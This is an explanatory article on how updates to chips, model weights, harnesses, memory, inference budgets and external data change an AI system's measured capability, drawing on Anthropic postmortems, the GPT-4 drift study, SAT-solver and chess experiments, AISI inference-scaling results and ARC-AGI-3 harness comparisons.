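# Do updates to hardware, software and external data make an AI system more capable, and how is that measured?

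## What counts as an update, and what counts as a capability

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a trained neural network, the machines that run it, the software around it, the data it can look up and the notes it keeps. Developers keep changing these parts after release, sometimes without announcing it. These updates often make the system more capable, though some make it worse. The size of any gain depends on which part changed and whether the other parts can use the change.

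### The parts of a system

The model is the neural network itself. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's Claude models compute a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random from the likelier candidates. That word is added to the text, and the computation starts again. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, so the user's request, any files and the earlier conversation must all fit inside it.

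Training sets the model's weights. A program runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material, such as sample conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-rated ones more likely.

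A coding assistant has many parts besides its model's weights. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, reads a user's code, edits files and runs commands. Anthropic runs the same models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for answers of equal quality from all of them. On August 25, 2025, the company put a faulty setting on its TPU servers, and Thai or Chinese characters began to appear in some answers to English questions, even though the weights had not changed.

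Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives examples of the remaining parts, all from spring 2026. The weights changed on April 16, when the company released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop around the model, changed the same day, when Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

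The inference budget is the computation a system may spend on one task. Anthropic cut it on March 4 by lowering the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the assistant look frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent after the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

Memory is whatever the system writes during use and reads again later. In Claude Code, this includes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. A March 26 update was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

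External data is what the assistant can look up, such as other code repositories or documentation. While investigating the memory bug, Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change and gave it the repositories it needed for full context. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how the same extra data can help a system with one model and not with another.

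These cases show what an update to each part looks like. Most of the updates went wrong, but companies publish this much detail when they have a fault to explain, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often updates do harm.

### Measured capability

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. To compare two versions of a system, a tester needs a number. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose it has N tasks, and write s for the complete setting of the system:

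s = (chips, weights, harness, external data, memory, inference budget)

Let pᵢ(s) be the chance that the system, in that setting, completes task i. Measured capability is then the average success over the set:

C(s) = [p₁(s) + p₂(s) + … + p_N(s)] / N

An update changes one entry of s and leaves the others as they were, producing s′. The update raised capability if C(s′) is larger than C(s), and the gain is C(s′) − C(s).

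The formula uses chances because the software draws tokens at random, so a system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, for an average of 70%. If an update changed those rates to 70% and 80%, the average would rise to 75%, but anyone who mainly needed the first task would be worse off.

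The success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds on 75% of single attempts will succeed three times running in about 42% of cases, and at least once in three tries in about 98%. Any of these figures could be reported, so a comparison before and after an update has to be based on the same one.

It is hard to hold the other parts of a system fixed. On April 16 Claude Code received new weights and a new prompt instruction together, so comparing the assistant before and after that date would have attributed the prompt's faults to the model. Anthropic separated the two effects by removing lines from the prompt and rerunning the tests. On one evaluation, the prompt change had caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Several weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set of evaluations had shown no loss. Both results are correct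 values of C for their own task sets, so a statement about capability is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

C describes a system rather than a model alone. Anthropic points out that testing an AI agent, a system that uses tools over many steps, always measures the harness and the model together. Scoring the model alone requires a convention, such as taking the best score anyone has reached with those weights in any harness. Elicitation is the search for the harness and prompts that produce that score. The result is a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better harness.

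Published definitions disagree on where a model ends and a system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects many of them. The company Mind Foundry describes a model as a mathematical representation that captures patterns in data. In 2022, Moës considered defining general-purpose AI systems by their score on an official European test suite. Under such a definition, a better harness could make a product qualify as a general-purpose AI system without any change to its weights.

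### Capability and behaviour

Behaviour is what a system does by default. It can change a lot while the system's capability stays the same, and a careless tester will mistake a change in behaviour for a change in capability.

The best-known case is from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had not explained what it changed between them. One test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent each answer straight to the site's automatic judge. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%.

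The June version had started to wrap its code in the marks that format code for display on a web page, and the judge could not run it. When the researchers stripped out everything that was not code, the March version still scored 52% and the June version scored 70%. In the formula's terms, they had measured one update in two harnesses. The update lowered the score by 42 points in the bare harness and raised it by 18 points, or nine problems out of fifty, in the stripping harness.

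The same update raised the score of a question-answering agent that searches Wikipedia from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the March version found the right answer but did not put it in the format that the agent's software expected, and the software returned an error.

Their test on prime numbers is harder to interpret. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay published in reply, added 500 numbers that were not. The June version did better on these, because it nearly always answered "not prime", while the March version nearly always answered "prime". Testing only primes had therefore made a change in the model's usual answer look like a sharp drop in skill.

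Chen and colleagues then mixed 500 primes with 500 composite numbers and still found a fall, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement with the essay. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, which included many even numbers and multiples of five, whereas the essay excluded every number with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give away the answer.

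A second change in behavior explains much of the remaining gap. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version replied with about four characters. Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, which narrowed the gap from 33 points to under nine. The experiment doesn't show whether a different prompt would have got the June version to reason step by step and get back to 84%.

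According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, capabilities come from the long and expensive first stage of training, while fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, mostly shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. This rule of thumb fits the GPT-4 results well. But the distinction is little help to users, as the essay acknowledges, because a program that relies on the old output format breaks whether the model's capabilities or only its behaviour changed.

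An AI product's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider can redirect to newer versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour over long conversations had reversed by the second test.

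### An earlier answer: grading machines by whether they can update

Some researchers once took the ability to receive updates as itself a mark of intelligence. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted all systems, people included, into seven grades. Grade 0 exists only in theory, and grade 1 holds things that exchange no information with a tester, such as stones. At the top, grade 6 is a limit at which every ability grows towards infinity. The grades between them turn on what happens to a system's store of knowledge:

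| Grade | Condition | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The store stays as the factory left it | Smart refrigerators, washing machines |
| 3 | The store can grow through upgrades, for instance by USB stick or CD | Home computers, mobile phones |
| 4 | The system also shares knowledge with others over a network | RoboEarth robots, Google Brain, ordinary websites |
| 5 | The system also creates new knowledge | Human beings |

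To move from grade 2 to grade 3, a system needs a store that grows over time. This condition includes no task or success rate, so a system keeps its grade whether an upgrade improves its work, worsens it or has no effect. Claude Code, which receives updates over a network, would be at grade 4 or higher, and it would have stayed there throughout March and April 2026 while successive updates made it worse.

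The grades also group very unequal systems together. Liu and colleagues placed AlphaGo, the Google program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in grade 3, on the grounds that Google upgraded it between matches, kept it away from online challengers and had it play by rules that people had set. Feldman (2017), in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI*, objected that smartphones got the same grade. He wrote that human players also learn from other humans, and that AlphaGo's makers could not predict its strategies.

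Alongside the grades the three researchers proposed an intelligence quotient for machines, and this does rest on tests:

Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), with a + b + c + d = 100%

Here I is the ability to take in knowledge, O the ability to put it out, S the ability to master and store it, and C the ability to create it; f gives the score for each. The coefficients are judgements about how much each ability matters. Liu and Shi (2015), in *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model*, had polled experts to set them at 10% for input, 10% for output, 15% for storage and 65% for creation. A system with perfect input, output and storage but no creativity would therefore score 35 out of 100, and an update to stored knowledge alone could add at most 15 points.

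Google's system scored 26.5 in 2014 and 47.28 in 2016, compared with 55.5 for a six-year-old child. This measured gain cannot be credited to any one update, because Google changed its hardware, software and data in the two years between the tests. The 2016 score is also hard to reconcile with the grades if the team kept its coefficients, because a score above 35 would then require some points for creation, which the grades allow only from grade 5 upwards.

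The team soon revised its scale. *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) added items such as recognising emotions and disguising true intentions. A score on the revised scale comes from different tasks, so comparing it with Google's 2016 score of 47.28 would not show whether Google's system had improved.

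## What new hardware changes

A faster machine does the same computation in less time. It may also complete tasks that an older machine could not, depending on the time limit and how well the program uses the extra speed. The clearest evidence comes from programs much simpler than a language model, because researchers can run an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old one.

### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

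Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They tested SAT solvers, programs that take a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and decide whether any combination of values makes it true. Each added variable doubles the number of combinations, so a program that tried them one by one could handle only about ten more variables in the same time on a machine a thousand times faster. Modern solvers instead use clause learning. When some choices of values lead to a contradiction, the solver records the cause as an extra condition and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

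The team ran three old solvers and three recent ones on a 1999 Pentium III computer and on a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The pooled rows count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
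| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Old solvers, pooled | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| New solvers, pooled | | 124 | 198 |

Take the best solver in each case. Old software on the old machine solved 73 formulas. The new machine alone raised this to 93, a gain of 20, and new software alone raised it to 106, a gain of 33. If the gains simply added up, the two updates together would have reached 126, but they reached 195. The other 69 formulas are the interaction, the part of the joint gain that neither update produces without the other:

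195 − 93 − 106 + 73 = 69

Because hardware and software interact, the amount of progress attributed to hardware depends on the order of the upgrades. Upgrading the hardware first adds 20 formulas, while upgrading it after the software adds 89, from 106 to 195.

The figure of 69 needs some care because each of the four numbers behind it comes from a different solver. The pooled rows avoid this problem and give a gain of 37 for either update alone and an interaction of 37. The test was nearly too easy to measure that interaction, because adding the two separate gains to the starting 87 gives 161, which left only 39 formulas for any interaction to add.

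The solvers gained very different amounts from the new machine. Grasp solved 73 formulas on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19 went from 77 to 195. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's weak result on the old machine, but they suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

Several solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style show a similar contrast. His clause-learning solver solved 31 formulas on the old machine and 98 on the new one. His version of the older search method solved 6 on the old machine and 4 on the new one, but when a separate step simplified the formulas first, it solved 4 on the old machine and 45 on the new one.

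Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but their rules limited how much the hardware could help. The rules excluded solvers that use many processors at once, and the memory limit kept the 2019 server from benefiting from most of its 128 gigabytes.

A smaller experiment on chess programs gave a comparable split. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading program. Over those years, affordable processors became about eight times faster at running it. Giving the 2013 version eight times the computation closed 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on the rating list used to measure the gap. The 2013 version needed about 32 times the computation to match the 2021 version. All the games were very fast, so the split may differ in slower games.

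### Turning speed into capability

A language model's weights define a fixed computation, and a faster chip does nearly the same computation in less time. If a tester allows the same number of tokens before and after a chip upgrade, the score should barely change. Capability rises when someone uses the time, money or memory that the new chip frees.

The simplest way to spend it is on more tokens per task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this link through the number of tokens a machine produces per second: the faster they come, the more reasoning fits into the same wait. If a chip produces r tokens a second and a user will wait t seconds, the budget is

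T = r × t

Doubling r doubles T. For a user with a fixed budget, a chip that halves the cost of a token also doubles T.

More memory also lets a developer offer a larger model or a longer context window. A model's weights must fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. The machine also stores intermediate results for every token in the context window, so a longer window needs more memory.

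A larger model and a larger token budget can partly replace each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation at inference to reach the same score. A larger token budget makes up for a smaller model less well on long, hard tasks, because larger models gain more from each extra token on them.

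A model can use extra tokens to extend and revise a single line of reasoning before it answers. In repeated sampling, the system produces many complete answers and selects one. A system can also score unfinished lines of reasoning and continue the promising ones. An agent can use the tokens to run for longer, with more commands, tests and chances to fix its own mistakes.

Repeated sampling makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but a user benefits only if something picks out that answer. Tests can do this for a computer program, but for a medical question there may be only another model's opinion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that such learned judges are valid only within limits set by their training. It adds that a larger compute budget does not necessarily improve performance for every method.

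### How success rises with the budget

In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular that measured the effect of larger token budgets on hacking tasks. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and a tool condensed the earlier history when the context window filled up. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

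Average success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. In symbols, with p as the success rate and T as the budget,

p(T) = a + b·log₁₀T

where a and b are constants for one model and one set of tasks. A chip that makes tokens k times cheaper therefore adds b·log₁₀k. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. On those numbers b is about 18 points, so a chip that halved the price of a token would add about five points, and the user would need four or five such halvings to gain the full 25. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can pass 100%.

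The success rate on a single task rises much more sharply than the smooth line. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that the number of tokens needed to succeed at a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. A system therefore goes from nearly always failing a task to often succeeding over a fairly narrow range of token budgets. The average rises smoothly because that range differs from task to task.

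AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, ties these thresholds to task length. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so the longest tasks are the first to fail when the token budget is small. One of them is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

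This pattern is also a reason to interpret rising bills with caution. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, separates two reasons why AI systems now use more tokens. They may use more tokens on the same task, or they may take on longer tasks that would also have cost more to give to a person. Only the extra spending on the same task buys capability in the sense of the formula above.

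The gain from a larger token budget differs widely between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same harness, with far more tokens than usual. The models could submit an answer, then revise it or try something different. In half the runs, the harness reported whether each submission was right. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, over the score at the top of the usual budget range.

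| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
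| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different causes. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, every model was still improving at the limit, but the usual budget of 7.3 million tokens was already large. The gain is larger when measured from a smaller budget, and AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied greatly between models.

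This study used a generous scoring rule that counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. The model also received more feedback than many users could supply. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions added 25 points when the harness marked each answer and 9 points when it did not.

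For a fixed number of tokens, a user must also choose between one long run and several short ones, which help only if each is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the largest budget into ten separate runs raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the split added less than three points, and it lowered the score for three of the newer models.

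*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines when starting a new run becomes better than extending a long one. It tracks four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, on a rating scale where independent repeats gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Every system kept improving, but the gains from extending a single run peaked and then shrank. Once those gains fall below 400 points per tenfold increase, additional tokens are better used on a new run.

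Newer models can usually make better use of a large budget. MIRI found a plateau in every period of model releases it studied, but the largest useful budget grew over time. Results on The Last Ones fit this pattern. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and was still making progress at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later tested a newer version of the model and found that it levelled off before that limit, at a high but not perfect score. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they ran on the task, also levelled off, apparently because it could get no further.

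A test with a low token limit can therefore miss much of the capability that an upgrade to cheaper chips would make available. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for one of its series, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what they can do.

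METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, concludes that a score at one level of spending is not enough if the score is still rising with spending, and suggests also reporting how fast it rises. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that a system may also use much less than its spending limit. A fair comparison therefore needs the tokens and money that each system actually used.

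### Open problems at a fixed price

A change in price can change a model's score on a test that limits spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduces such a test, made up of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

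The number of solutions counted depended on a price correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's true rates were about twice as high, so attempts stopped at the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. The same run therefore contains two solutions under a $300 limit and three under a limit of about $550. If a new chip had halved the cost of Astra's tokens and OpenAI had passed on the saving, the disproof would have cost about $200 and counted. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the model paced its work using a spending display that was also wrong.

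Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and varied harnesses. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, so the average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to over $44,000. AISI and Irregular saw the same rise on their hardest hacking tasks. The cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more money goes into runs that can no longer succeed.

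Larger budgets only partly explain the extra solutions. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so luck and repetition also mattered. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures without success, but these failures did not show that the problems could not be solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026, many of them in a release of proofs by OpenAI. Those proofs do not belong on Astra's curve because they came from a different effort with a different budget.

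### Memory for the agent's programs

A coding agent's model runs on one set of machines. The agent installs software, runs programs and tests its work on a separate, ordinary computer, which is often rented. Upgrading that computer can also raise the agent's score.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a version of the command-line benchmark in the table above. The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's environment if it exceeded its allowance even for an instant.

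Success was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway.

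Beyond three times the recommended amount, crashes fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. The agent could now solve new tasks because it could install large packages or run test programs that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of Python tools. With little memory, the installation fails before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. On this task, a memory upgrade helps only the models that install the Python tools, much as the 2019 server helped MapleSat19 and did little for Grasp.

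The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Increasing memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic suggests doubting any lead of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers have published and matched their settings. It recommends that benchmarks state two figures for each task, a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system shuts the task down, so that brief peaks in memory use don't end a run.

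### Rounding errors and faulty servers

New hardware can also make a system worse. Chips often run faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and developers adopt such formats to save money. Storing 70 billion weights in four bits each instead of sixteen cuts the memory they need from 140 gigabytes to 35, but it also rounds the weights, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. The rounded model may do somewhat worse on every task. A test that gives both models the same number of tokens can show only this loss. On an equal budget, the rounded model can use more tokens because it is cheaper to run, and the extra tokens may make up for the loss.

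Rounding can make a model's answers vary even when its weights stay the same. A computer rounds after each step of a long sum, so the total depends on the order of the steps. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

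Different chips split their sums in different ways. The same chip may also split them differently from one moment to the next, because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The differences in the results are tiny, but they can change the next token when two candidates are almost equally likely, and then all the text after it can change too. The same question can therefore get different answers at busy and quiet hours, even if the software always picks the most likely token instead of choosing at random. This adds to the run-to-run noise that any comparison of two versions has to account for.

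Rounding contributed to one of the faults Anthropic described in its September 2025 postmortem. The model calculated next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the software that prepares programs for Google's TPU chips moved some of the steps to 32 bits. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most likely, and the system could drop the most likely token from the candidates. A related shortcut for finding the most likely tokens gave badly wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly slower.

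During the same weeks, the faulty TPU setting put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, and a routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long contexts. Each fault affected only some of the machines, so some users got poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

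## What new software around the same model changes

A language model turns text into more text. It can open a file, run a program or recall yesterday's work only through the software around it, called the harness. A developer can rewrite the harness without altering the model's weights, and on some benchmarks doing so changes the score by tens of points.

### What a harness does at each step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The harness builds the first prompt from the request, its standing instructions, and a list of tools and how to call them. The model might output a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget.

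Each component removes a particular kind of failure.

| Component | What it does | Failure it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt builder | Puts the task, rules and relevant files into the input | The model lacks a fact it needs or answers in the wrong format |
| Tools | Offer actions such as searching, editing and running code | The model guesses at something it could look up or compute |
| Call execution | Carries out the model's request and returns the result | A sound plan has no effect |
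| Context management | Trims or summarises old text as the context window fills | The run stops, or the model loses its plan and earlier findings |
| Checks | Test the work before accepting an answer | The model stops with the work broken or half done |
| Retries | Ask again after an invalid reply or a failed call | One formatting slip ends the run |

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, publishes a harness in which a model plays simple games. The model can return its move in a fixed data format. If a reply in that format is invalid, the harness prompts the model again instead of trying to interpret the invalid reply. It also trims overlong fields to keep each message to the game server within 16 kilobytes.

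Changing one component of the software around a model can let it reliably complete a task it had always failed. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that had to search twice for passages to answer a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In the original harness, the second search restated the question, and the model never reached the passage on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. In a revised harness, the second search used the name found by the first. The same model then reached the passage in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

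### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) was an early attempt to compare such improvements, when most systems were much simpler than today's agents. It reviewed post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise the model's work), methods for choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of these also change the model's weights, so the category is wider than harness updates.

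Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p, and the enhancement raises its score to p\*. Let C′ be the training computation at which a plain model would reach p\*. The compute-equivalent gain is

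CEG = C′ / C

For example, suppose that ten times the training computation adds 10 points to a benchmark score, and that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. An enhancement that adds 7 points then satisfies

10 × log₁₀(CEG) = 7, so CEG = 10^0.7 ≈ 5

The enhancement's 7-point gain equals the gain from about five times the training computation. This estimate depends heavily on how much extra computation raises the score. If ten times the computation added only 5 points, the same gain would equal that from 10^1.4, or about 25, times the computation. A large factor can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training does little for that benchmark.

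Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
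| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing solutions | A fine-tuned model rates 100 candidates | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

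The last column matters for interpreting the others because a system that writes 100 solutions and picks one gets part of its gain from a larger inference budget, which the user pays for on every question.

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower limit on the gain. Toolformer, for instance, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool. For LATS on a question-answering test, they calculated a gain of about 400 from a line through only two data points, and they called the figure very uncertain. The estimated gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller when they repeated the calculation with data from newer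 models.

Gains from different enhancements may not multiply, or even add, when combined. Training on cleaner scientific text gave a gain of about 5 times on science benchmarks, and at least 6 times when the system also took a majority vote over many answers. On mathematics benchmarks, the gain was at least 67 times without the vote and at least 2,000 times with it. Most of these figures are lower limits, so they don't show exactly how much the vote added. The measure also cannot be calculated for tasks that the plain model cannot attempt at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, which are often the tasks people build a harness for.

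### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A direct test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the harness. In September 2026 ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs to complete each level, compared with the number needed by the median person who completed it.

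The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarise long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

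| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

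The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 35.9 points. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be noise. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level, so the large differences between the columns did not come from extra spending.

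OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after its older model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

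ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which kind of score better measures a model. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In its report on the benchmark's launch, the technology news site The Decoder gave another reason for excluding custom harnesses: the benchmark is meant to test the model's intelligence, and a custom harness can contain its builders' intelligence. In one experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

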